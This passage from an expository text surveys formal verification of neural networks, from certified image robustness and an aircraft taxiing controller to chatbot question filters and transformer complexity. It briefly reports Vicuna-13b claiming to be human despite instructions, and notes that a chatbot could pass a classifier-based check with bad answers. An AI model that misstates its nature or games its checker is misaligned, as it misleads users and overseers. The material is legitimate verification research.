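*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the share of test images with such a proof certified accuracy, and describes it as the main measure in this field. It is a lower limit on a network's real robustness, because a timeout counts as a failure. In the first two rows, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy. But if every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The figures therefore don't show which network is more robust, so slow verification also makes it harder to choose between networks.

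Stronger training can almost remove this uncertainty, but it lowers accuracy further. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* reports results for a CIFAR-10 network that classifies only 54% of 200 test images correctly. For changes of up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness on 39.5% of the images, and PGD failed to find a change that caused a misclassification on the same share, so none of the 200 images was left undecided.

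Recent improvements in training have been small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports average gains of 1.8 percentage points in ordinary accuracy and 0.9 in certified accuracy, and describes them as in line with the best recent work.

### Why one image at a time is not exhaustive

Model checking covered every state that the robot and satellite programs could reach in the model, whereas a robustness proof covers every point in one box around one chosen image. There are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible digital images of CIFAR-10's size. Covering them all with boxes of radius 1/255 would take at least 10⁵⁹³² boxes, and the test set has 10,000 images to center boxes on.

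Most of those images are meaningless noise, so nobody needs proofs about all of them, but the proofs also miss realistic images. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification*, CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 0.212 apart, measured by the colour value that differs most. That is 54 times the radius of a 1/255 box, so the boxes leave large gaps between them. A second photograph of a cat, taken a moment later from a slightly different angle, would almost certainly fall outside the box around the first. To require correct labels on all realistic photographs, an engineer would need a formal description of them, which is the difficulty Bollig's dog classifier illustrates.

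Athavale and colleagues avoid choosing images by verifying global robustness, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs. Any network that uses two labels must assign different labels to some nearby inputs, so the researchers require labels to match only when the network is highly confident about both inputs. A proof has to follow two runs of the network at once, which limited earlier work on this property to 15 ReLU units. The new method handles 500 in a single layer, or six layers of 50, still far fewer than the image classifiers in the competition have. A successful proof would not show that the labels are correct, because a network that confidently labels every image "cat" is also globally robust.

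## A neural controller that steers an aircraft from camera images

The robustness proofs for image classifiers covered small boxes around chosen photographs, because nobody has a formal description of all realistic ones. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a second neural network, which generates images, in place of that description. With it they checked a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. (Sydney Katz led this work, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

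The aircraft is a simulated Cessna that moves at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing. Software shrinks each camera image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. From these 128 numbers, a network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the runway's. A fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle φ, which the aircraft updates once a second:

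φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The researchers wanted to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 metres of the centre line, and settles near the centre. Each steering decision moves the aircraft, which changes the next image and therefore the next decision. A proof has to cover this whole loop, so bounds on a single run of the network are only a first step.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

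Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 flight-simulator images, taken at random positions and headings along a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Such a network consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the originals. This generator receives p and θ, so it learns what the runway looks like from each position. It also receives two latent variables, numbers without an assigned meaning, which account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as how much of a painted centre-line dash is visible.

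The researchers then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) instead of 128, and a verifier can bound its output over ranges of all four. The first generator was too complex for most verification tools, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to imitate it.

### What the proof covers

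A proof about the combined network covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, and no others. The researchers limited the latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because values closer to −1 or 1 often produced images with visible flaws. They left other weather conditions and times of day to future work.

A bad generator can make a proof easier to obtain. One of the ReLU generators that Katz and colleagues trained appeared to produce only images of the view between the dashes of the centre line. With that generator, a controller that failed whenever it saw a dash could still pass the check. To detect such gaps, the researchers took each training image and used a verifier to find the closest image that each generator could produce. The faulty generator was further from the training images than the one they chose.

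Even a good generator is unlikely to reproduce a camera image exactly, so the proof may not cover the training images either. Katz and colleagues suggest extending the proof to include small pixel changes to each generated image, so that it would cover any real image close enough to a generated one.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, make the latent variables easier to interpret. They record the conditions under which the simulator draws each image, such as the lighting, and train a network to reproduce the image from the state and those conditions. A range of latent values then corresponds to a range of physical conditions. A 50,000-parameter version reproduced unseen runway images more accurately than the 232,000-parameter generator from the taxiing proof. However, the researchers acknowledge that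 no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

### Following the loop cell by cell

Katz and colleagues analysed the loop as follows:

1. Divide the positions (−11 to 11 metres) and headings (−30 to 30 degrees) into 128 × 128 = 16,384 rectangular cells. Each is about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller can choose, over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
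3. Use the equations of motion to compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Treat every cell that overlaps this box as a successor.
5. Begin with the cells that contain the starting states, find their successors, then the successors of those, and so on.

The equations of motion are

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ

θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. In the third step, the largest next heading comes from combining the largest heading in the cell with the largest steering angle.

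The result is a finite graph, which a program can search much as the model checker searched the delivery robot's states. The graph is an over-approximation, so a path that leads off the runway may be one the aircraft cannot take. If no path from a cell leads off the runway, the aircraft will stay on the runway from any starting state in that cell, for all images the generator can produce.

The researchers started with every position on the runway and headings within 10 degrees of straight. The set of reachable cells shrank to a small region near the centre line and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The researchers could not rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway from some other starting cells, where it is near the edge, pointing outwards, and probably has too little time to turn.

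### How the errors grow

A simpler example shows why the analysis needs cells. Suppose the aircraft's only state variable is its position x, and the controller moves it 60% of the way back to the centre line at each step. If it starts within 4 metres of the line, it is within 1.6 metres after one step and 0.64 metres after two.

Now suppose a verifier stores only ranges. The position lies between −4 and 4, so the correction, −0.6x, lies between −2.4 and 2.4. Adding the two ranges gives −6.4 to 6.4. To end up 6.4 metres to the right, an aircraft already 4 metres to the right would have to move another 2.4 metres right, which the controller would never make it do. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.6, and after two steps the verifier can no longer prove that the aircraft is on the runway.

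With cells 1 metre wide, the error is smaller. For the cell between 3 and 4 metres, the correction lies between −2.4 and −1.8, so the computed range for the next position is 0.6 to 2.2, while the true range is 1.2 to 1.6. The verifier then rounds the computed range outwards to whole cells, which gives 0 to 3.

| Step | True maximum distance | One range | 1-metre cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m |
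| 1 | 1.6 m | 6.4 m | 3 m |
| 2 | 0.64 m | 10.24 m | 2 m |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 16.38 m | 2 m |

The cells are enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, but not that it ever gets closer than 2 metres to the line. With half-metre cells, the closest provable distance would be 1 metre.

Halving the width of the cells doubles their number with one state variable, quadruples it with two, and multiplies it by 4,096 with twelve. Adding a variable with 128 divisions multiplies the number of cells by 128. In the taxiing problem, a third variable, such as speed, would raise the number from 16,384 to 2.1 million, and a fourth would raise it to 268 million.

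### Tighter bounds for the taxiing aircraft

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced both kinds of error on the same aircraft. To avoid impossible combinations of state and steering, they tracked which steering angles belong to which states. To round less often, they joined two copies of the loop into one larger network and rounded to whole cells only after the second step.

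| Method | Cells reached from one cell in two steps | Cells in the final region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| State and steering linked, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| State and steering linked, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

When Cai and colleagues doubled the cells' width and height, only the two-step method's bounds were still good enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. But that method took 77 times as much computing as the one-step method. With a third state variable that has 128 divisions, even the one-step method would need about nine months, if the time per cell stayed the same.

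### A car that brakes more often than it needs to

Rounding does more damage when a controller acts frequently. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that estimates its distance to an obstacle from camera images and adjusts its brakes 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into a 100 × 100 grid, so each cell spans 0.6 metres of distance.

A car that is almost 60 metres away and moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres between decisions. That movement can take it into the next cell, and because the analysis rounds to whole cells, it then allows the car to be anywhere in that cell. In the analysis, the car can therefore advance a whole cell at every step and hit the obstacle in about five seconds, so the one-step method could not prove any cell safe. Joining three steps proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations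 found collisions from another 3,463 cells, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

When the controller made fewer decisions per second, the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 7.4% at 10 decisions a second and to 3.5% at five. At 10 a second, the controller did slightly worse in simulation.

Akinwande and colleagues have since settled every cell of the original 20-decision version, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions from 3,464. More than half of the proofs relied on backward analysis, which starts from the collision and finds the states that could lead to it. If the car cannot be in any of those states at some intermediate step, it cannot crash in the remaining time. No controller could prevent most of the collisions they found. Even with full braking, the car needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, so a collision is unavoidable from roughly 32% of the starting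 region.

The system has two state variables and uses images of 32 × 32 pixels. Checking it completely took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, about 880 of them on the last fifth of the cells. For colour images, the researchers have settled just over 80% of the cells in 550 hours and have not yet analysed nearly all of the rest. They used a convolutional network to estimate the distance. When they replaced it with a network of similar size that uses attention, the main operation in transformers, the number of cells they could prove in 10 hours fell from 120 to 55.

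### Controllers without cameras

Closed loops are difficult to verify even when the controller receives the state directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for such systems. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, whose networks all had at most a thousand neurons. The tools mostly carry a flexible shape forward through time, rather than using a fixed grid, and split the starting region if the shape becomes too large. The returning tools settled essentially the same cases as in 2025, although one became much faster.

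One benchmark tests whether an aircraft that follows a series of advisories avoids a collision, a question the Reluplex paper left open. It uses a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The intruder starts about 130 feet below, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the aircraft is safe when it starts out descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second, but not at 25.5 or 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder, only 19.5 is safe. Each check used one of these two strategies throughout, while the full benchmark lets the pilot choose differently at every step.

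Extra dimensions and long runs caused most of the trouble elsewhere:

- A quadrotor has twelve state variables, six of which can start anywhere in a range. The tool CROWN-Reach split the starting region into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. CORA, which uses curved shapes, took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six ranges was a hundredth of its intended width.
- A cart balances a pole by acting every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps. CORA proved that the pole settles upright, but only from a starting region with 40% of the intended width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume.
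- No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the safety rule, which is nonlinear.

As with image classifiers, training can make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

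### When one small network runs repeatedly

Better tools will not remove all of this difficulty. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study a ReLU network with four units per layer that receives its own output as its next input. The question is whether it can get from a given starting region to a given target region, such as a set of unsafe states. The answer depends on how the problem limits the number of steps:

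| Limit on the number of steps | Length of the limit for a million steps | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written in unary, as a row of marks | 1,000,000 marks | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | 20 digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | – | undecidable |

If the step limit is written in unary, a verifier can write out one copy of the network per step. The copies form an ordinary deep network whose size is proportional to the length of the problem, so the question is no harder than verifying a single network, which is already NP-complete. Each extra digit in a binary limit doubles the possible number of copies. NEXP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in exponential time, given a suitable certificate. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

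Without a limit, no program can answer the question correctly in every case, even if the starting region is a single point. If the answer is yes, running the network will eventually confirm it, but a run that has not yet reached the target might still reach it later.

The proof uses the network described earlier, which simulates a Turing machine, a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. One of the network's four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's head, nearest symbol first. A second stores the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape. Each tape symbol is a digit in a base-4 fraction, with 1 standing for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1. Leaving out the internal state, the tape "1, 0, 1" becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

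To read the first digit of a number x, the network computes

1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4)

which equals 3 for x = 55/64. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting this digit removes it from the front, leaving 7/16, the code for "0, 1". Adding a digit to the front works the other way round: add it to the number and divide by 4. Suppose the machine replaces the symbol it has just read with 0 and moves right. The network removes the 3 from the right-hand tape and adds a 1 to the left-hand tape. If the left-hand tape was "0", or 1/4, it becomes (1/4 + 1)/4 = 5/16, the code for "0, 0".

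A verifier that could settle every question about such loops could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The argument holds only for exact arithmetic. If a computer stores each of the four numbers in 32 bits, they have at most 2¹²⁸ combinations, so the loop must eventually repeat. A checker could in principle settle the question by checking every combination, but there are far too many.

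The theorem is about the hardest loops, and the taxiing controller was not one of them. It still applies to any tool meant to handle every loop built from ReLU networks. This includes tools that allow new camera images at each step, because they would also have to handle loops that ignore the images.

### Proving safety for all time from one step

A verifier can prove some controllers safe for unlimited time without following them step by step. The simplest way is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. To prove that a set is invariant, the verifier only has to check that one step from any state in the set leads back into the set. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe states, the system never reaches an unsafe one.

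The taxiing analysis produced an invariant automatically. Once the set of reachable cells stopped changing, it already contained all of its successors, so the 16-second calculation also covers all later times. In the simplified example, the region within 2 metres of the centre line is invariant for the same reason.

A Lyapunov function gives a similar proof without a grid. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that decreases at every step. For the simplified aircraft, V(x) = x² works. One step changes x to 0.4x, so V falls to 16% of its previous value. If the aircraft starts within 4 metres of the centre line, V is at most 16, and because V never rises, the aircraft stays within 4 metres. The taxiing controller's estimates are noisy, so it cannot bring the aircraft exactly to the centre line. Its Lyapunov function would have to be allowed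 to rise slightly in a small region around the line.

Checking a proposed Lyapunov function V means showing that V decreases in one step from every state in a region, for every permitted latent value. If V is also a ReLU network and the equations of motion are linear, this is an ordinary verification problem for a single network. The problem can still be hard, but its size does not depend on how long the system runs.

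The difficulty is finding the function. Some safe loops have no certificate that a program could check. If they all had one, a verifier could settle every case by running the loop to look for a violation while trying every possible certificate in turn, and the undecidability theorem rules this out. Bournez and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that loops which never move two states further apart would avoid the two harder levels of the table. Their Turing machine has to multiply differences by 4 to read its tape, which such a loop could not do.

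## A safety filter for chatbot questions

The taxiing proof used a generator to describe the images a camera might send. A chatbot's input is harder to describe, because users can ask the same question in countless ways. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that small classifiers recognise certain questions however the user words them. One classifier detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects requests for medical advice. Each would act as a filter in front of a language model and send the questions it recognises to a simple program with fixed answers.

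Ladner and colleagues note that EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Casadio and colleagues first tried having the chatbot handle this itself, by telling Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, to give a fixed reply to any question about its nature. Its F1 score, which is lowered by both missed questions and false alarms, was about 55%, and it claimed to be human at least five times. Newer models follow instructions much better, but a high test score does not prove that a model never misses a question.

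### From a sentence to a box

The robot questions come from the R-U-A-Robot dataset, which has 6,800 sentences. Half of them call for disclosure, including 680 labeled as ambiguous. The medical dataset has 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 other sentences, collected from sites such as Reddit.

A region of text takes four steps to build and check:

1. Make variants of a sentence. A program adds typos, deletes or repeats words, or changes the tense, and a language model rephrases the whole sentence.
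2. Turn each variant into a vector of 30 numbers with an embedding model, a network trained to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors.
3. For each of the 30 numbers, find the lowest and highest values among the variants. These ranges define a box.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 ReLU units and two outputs, or about 4,200 weights and biases. The embedding model has 22 million parameters, but the verifier does not have to analyse it. To check whether a proof covers a new sentence, one runs the embedding model on the sentence and sees whether the resulting vector is in the box.

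A box can include points that are not close to any of the sentences it was built around. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and a question and its variants landed at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The smallest box around them also contains (0.6, 0.7), which is not close to any of the three. A triangle would fit better, but computing the equivalent shape for seven points in 30 dimensions takes on the order of 7¹⁵ steps, or about 5 trillion. Casadio and colleagues instead make the boxes smaller by rotating the axes to match the directions in which the sentences vary most. Zonotopes also fit better than boxes. The verifier CORA proved 56% of one set of medical regions with zonotopes and 29% with rotated boxes, but the leading complete verifiers do not accept zonotopes as input regions.

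### Empty boxes and missed paraphrases

A box contains infinitely many points, and most of them correspond to no sentence, so a proof about the box may cover no sentences except the ones used to draw it. A user may also word a question so that its vector falls outside every box, and then the proof doesn't cover it. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap.

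The table reports verifiability, the percentage of boxes that a verifier proves, and generalisability, the percentage of newly generated variants that fall inside the boxes. The classifiers had ordinary training, and the verifier was ERAN, which relies on bound propagation.

| Region | Robot questions: boxes proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: variants inside |
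|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| A cube 0.1 wide around each sentence | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| A box around each sentence's variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| A cube 0.01 wide around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain very few new variants. The medical ones contained 10 of 11,209, and Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger regions contain more variants but are harder to verify. Boxes drawn around variants reduce this trade-off. For robot questions, the boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more variants and the verifier proves more of the boxes.

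These boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the smallest box that holds the whole training set. The fraction is so small partly because the space has 30 dimensions, where halving every side of a box divides its volume by a billion. The boxes still catch 48% of the new variants because related sentences cluster tightly. However, the new variants come from the same original sentences and mostly the same kinds of edits, so we can't infer much from this figure about questions that users word from scratch.

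Training can raise the share of boxes proved. Casadio and colleagues ran the PGD attack inside each box and trained the classifier on the points it found. They checked the results with Marabou, a complete verifier that grew out of Reluplex. The share proved rose from 12% to 45% for robot questions and from 62% to 82% for medical ones, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data without the attack lowered the medical figure to 38%.

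In their last experiment, the researchers used more varied rephrasings and discarded those whose vectors pointed in a clearly different direction from the original's. This made the boxes smaller, but the proved boxes together contained more variants, presumably because the verifier could prove more boxes.

| | Boxes proved | New variants inside a proved box |
|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, all rephrasings | 15.9% | 19.0% |
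| Robot questions, after discarding | 21.9% | 21.7% |
| Medical questions, all rephrasings | 70.6% | 70.1% |
| Medical questions, after discarding | 73.5% | 70.6% |

Almost four in five variants of the robot questions therefore have no proof, though the classifier still labels them, usually correctly. The special training raised the share of reworded robot questions it recognised in the test set from 72% to 94%, but it also raised the share of flagged sentences that were false alarms from 5% to 17%. With a larger embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters, the share of boxes proved fell to 12% for robot questions and 25% for medical ones.

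### What the 2026 competition settled

The researchers also turned their boxes into safeNLP, the text benchmark in the verification competition. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of its boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, so verification is no longer the obstacle for classifiers this small.

The counterexamples are difficult to interpret, though. Each is a list of 30 numbers, rather than a picture that anyone can look at, as it would be for an image classifier. The list may not correspond to any sentence, and the embedding has no inverse to turn it back into one. The 662 counterexamples therefore do not show that a user could fool the classifier by rewording any of those 662 questions.

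### Boxes with the wrong sentences in them

Even when a proof shows that every point in a box gets the same label, that label can be wrong. Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

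Casadio and colleagues searched for such cases using variants of sentences from the other class, and found them in 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes and none of the 989 medical ones. One was "You a chump", a variant of an insult that resembles "Are you a robot?" In this filter, the mistake only causes an unnecessary disclosure. If the boxes described safe questions instead, the same mistake could let through a dangerous question that the proof had certified as safe.

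The researchers also asked two people to judge 290 variants. For robot questions that Vicuna had rephrased, one judge thought 78% still deserved their label and the other thought 70% did. Some medical rephrasings were odd, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!" Across all the variants, the judges' agreement score for labels was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Such scores tend to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here, and the researchers partly blame ambiguous robot questions. Still, the judges disagreed about which category some sentences belonged to, and a specification has to define this.

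### Regions made from word lists

Earlier work by Robin Jia and colleagues (a different Jia from the one who studied rounding errors) and by Huang and colleagues, both in 2019, defined regions directly in terms of words. Each word in a text has a fixed list of permitted replacements. If a text has 20 words and each position allows five choices, there are 5²⁰ possible texts, or about 10¹⁴. But 20 short lists define the whole set, and a program can easily check whether a text belongs to it.

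A verifier can cover all these texts without running the classifier on each. For example, a simple classifier might give every word in a film review a number, add up the numbers and label the review positive if the total is above zero. A program can find the lowest possible total by picking the lowest number at each position, which takes 100 lookups instead of 10¹⁴ runs.

The networks of 2019 were more complicated, with about 100,000 parameters, but the idea was similar. Each word has its own vector, so the verifier can use intervals to bound the vectors of the permitted words at each position, then compute the resulting bounds through the rest of the network. According to Casadio and colleagues, Jia's team applied this to film reviews and to deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Huang's team also allowed changes to single characters.

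These regions also contain points that match no word, which can make a true property harder to prove. But they over-approximate a known set, so a successful proof covers every text the designer listed. By contrast, nobody can list in advance which texts a box around sentence vectors covers.

However, the guarantee covers only one-for-one word replacements, which cannot turn "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?" because the second question has more words. The lists can also be wrong. Casadio and colleagues point out that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Later methods certify word substitutions for models with up to about a billion parameters by sampling many noisy versions of the input, but there is a small probability that a certificate is false.

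### Proving something about every text

A guarantee for a chatbot would ideally cover everything a user might type, not only texts close to a chosen sentence. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write such a guarantee as

∀w ∈ D: R(M(w)) = 1

Here D is the domain, the set of texts that the guarantee covers. M is the model, and R is a test that gives 1 if the model's output for the text w is acceptable. They argue that a proof is feasible only if D has a symbolic description, such as a logical constraint or a regular language (a set of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise). If D is every text up to a certain length, a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to run the model on every such text.

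To see why, suppose that such a verifier skips one text and declares the property proved. Another model could give the same outputs on every other text and fail on that one. The verifier could not distinguish the two models, so it would also declare the faulty one safe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens.

But a symbolic description is not enough by itself. "Every text of ten tokens" is short and exact, yet a black-box verifier might still have to run the model on every text described, which would take 5²⁰ runs for the word-substitution region. The description helps when the verifier can handle many texts at once, either by reading the model's weights or by replacing the model with a finite abstraction. The problem may still be hard, since verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete even over a box.

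### Why "harmful" and "honest" are hard to specify

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot refuses every harmful request. The domain D is then the set of harmful requests, and no program can decide exactly which texts belong to it. A nurse, a novelist and someone in danger might all ask for the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words, so a rule based only on the text cannot distinguish between them.

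Even when the text contains enough information, the rule has to recognise every way of wording the request. Casadio and colleagues argue that no perfect embedding can exist, because no algorithm can compute similarity of meaning in general. Questions about whether a chatbot is a robot are a much simpler category than harmful requests, yet a tenth of the sentences in R-U-A-Robot were ambiguous. The researchers who built it wonder whether "what is your favorite food" should prompt a chatbot to disclose what it is.

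For a proof that a chatbot always answers honestly, the missing part is the test R. "I am human" is honest when a person says it and false when a chatbot does, so the words alone do not settle the matter. An honest speaker says what they believe. For a BDI agent r, a developer could write this in AJPF's property language:

□(A(r, say(p)) → B(r, p))

In words, whenever the agent's last action was to say p, p follows from its beliefs. AJPF can check this for a BDI agent. A language model has no explicit list of beliefs, and researchers have no agreed way to extract one from its weights, so the B in the formula has nothing definite to refer to. Testing for truth instead of honesty would not help much, because the test would need a formal record of every fact the chatbot might mention.

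### Substitutes and what they cost

One reply is that a classifier can supply the missing definition. If "harmful" means "flagged by this classifier", a developer can state formally that the system sends every harmful request to the fixed-answer program. Ordinary model checking could prove this for all texts, because the proof depends only on the few lines of code that act on the classifier's output.

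The proof no longer covers harmful requests that the classifier misses. The classifier already flags every point in a proved box, so using the boxes together with the classifier cannot catch more questions, although Casadio and colleagues suggest it for that purpose. The developer can use the boxes to identify which questions the classifier is certain to catch.

A classifier that judges the chatbot's answers could also replace the test R. A proof would then have to cover the language model and the classifier together, and the chatbot could pass by giving bad answers that the classifier accepts.

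Another option is to restrict users to a formal task language. For example, a pharmacy assistant might accept only questions of the form "dose of [medicine] for [age group]". With 500 medicines and six age groups, there are 3,000 possible questions. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, a program can ask all 3,000 and compare the answers with a reference table. A richer grammar could allow many more wordings, but only those its writers thought of. R-U-A-Robot combines sentences generated from a grammar with others collected from crowdworkers and existing sources.

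A formal task language prevents users from asking questions in their own words, and being able to do so is the main reason to use a language model. For 3,000 fixed questions, the reference table would be enough. A second model could translate ordinary sentences into the formal language, and a model checker could then examine everything after the translation. But the proof would not show that the translation matches what the user meant, because what the user meant has no formal definition either.

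## Transformers over all strings, and GPT-2 layer by layer

Regions of text are hard to define, but a developer can instead try to prove a property over all possible strings, for example that a filter rejects every text containing a certain marker. Theorists have studied such questions for the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They have shown that for some versions, finding the answer can take an astronomical amount of memory, and that for others no algorithm can always find it. Researchers who want proofs about real models such as GPT-2 have therefore kept to small regions around single texts.

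### Attention and the emptiness problem

A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a small network processes every position separately, and attention moves information between positions. Attention uses three vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. To update position n, the layer multiplies that position's query q by each key kᵢ to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and averages the values vᵢ with those weights. Agarwal and colleagues write the result as

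h = (e^(q·k₁) v₁ + … + e^(q·kₙ) vₙ) / (e^(q·k₁) + … + e^(q·kₙ))

This way of computing weights is called softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Theorists often replace softmax with something simpler. Unique hard attention copies the value from the one position with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the rightmost. Average-hard attention averages the values at all positions that share the highest score.

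A transformer can serve as a yes/no test on strings if it computes one number at the last position and accepts the string when that number is positive. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the model accepts any string. Many verification questions reduce to it. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) gives the example of a model that should reject every input containing a suspicious symbol. This property fails exactly when the model accepts some string that contains such a symbol.

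### A small transformer with a huge counter

In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that emptiness and equivalence (whether two transformers accept the same strings) are both EXPSPACE-complete for transformers with unique hard attention. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory exponential in the input's size.

The proof shows that a small transformer can enforce a very long count. In the paper's example, the model accepts only strings such as

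0000a#0001b#0010c#0011b# … #1111b#

Each block consists of a four-bit number, a letter and a separator. The numbers must increase by one from block to block, and only certain letters may follow one another. Attention can check both rules. Each separator attends to the previous separator and compares the two numbers, and each letter attends to the previous letter. Every accepted string has 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, an accepted string would have over a million blocks and 23 million symbols, but the transformer would be only slightly larger.

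The counter can also restart at zero, so that each full count forms one row of a grid. If positions with the same number get the highest score, a block can also attend to the block in the same column of the previous row. The transformer can then check that every block fits its neighbours in both directions. Such a grid can record the run of a Turing machine, with each row holding the tape at one step. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n can therefore accept exactly the strings that record a successful run of a given machine with 2ⁿ tape cells. Deciding whether such a run exists is EXPSPACE-complete.

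One of these machines counts in binary on its 2ⁿ cells, from all zeros to all ones. This takes at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, so the shortest string that the matching transformer accepts is at least that long. For n = 10, it has more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. Nobody could find it by testing, and a search limited to shorter strings would wrongly suggest that the model accepts nothing. Converting the transformer into a finite automaton for a model checker doesn't help, because the automaton would need about as many states as the string has symbols.

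Like NEXP-complete problems, EXPSPACE-complete ones provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Bergsträßer and colleagues add that, under standard assumptions, the hardest cases take doubly exponential time. An algorithm can still solve the problem by translating the transformer into a formula of temporal logic, the language used for the delivery robot's properties, and then checking the formula. The formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer, and checking it takes memory polynomial in its length.

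The result describes the worst case and depends on details of the model. The counter relies on finding the most recent match. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost, the problem's complexity drops to NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training produces such compact transformers, and they leave softmax with fixed precision to future work.

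### Averages that multiply

Softmax creates a different difficulty because it can average over the whole text. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the emptiness problem is undecidable for softmax and average-hard transformers with only two attention layers, even if the transformers do not record the order of the symbols.

The proof uses averages to multiply. If all scores are equal, attention gives every position the same weight. Take the string "aaabb" with an end marker, six symbols in all. If each "a" contributes 1 and everything else 0, the average is 3/6, so every position now holds the share of a's. To multiply by the number of b's, each "b" keeps this value y and every other position replaces it with 0. A ReLU unit can do this by computing

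ReLU(y − (1 − u))

where u is 1 at each "b" and 0 elsewhere. The new average is (2 × 3/6)/6 = 1/6, which equals (3 × 2)/6², the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length.

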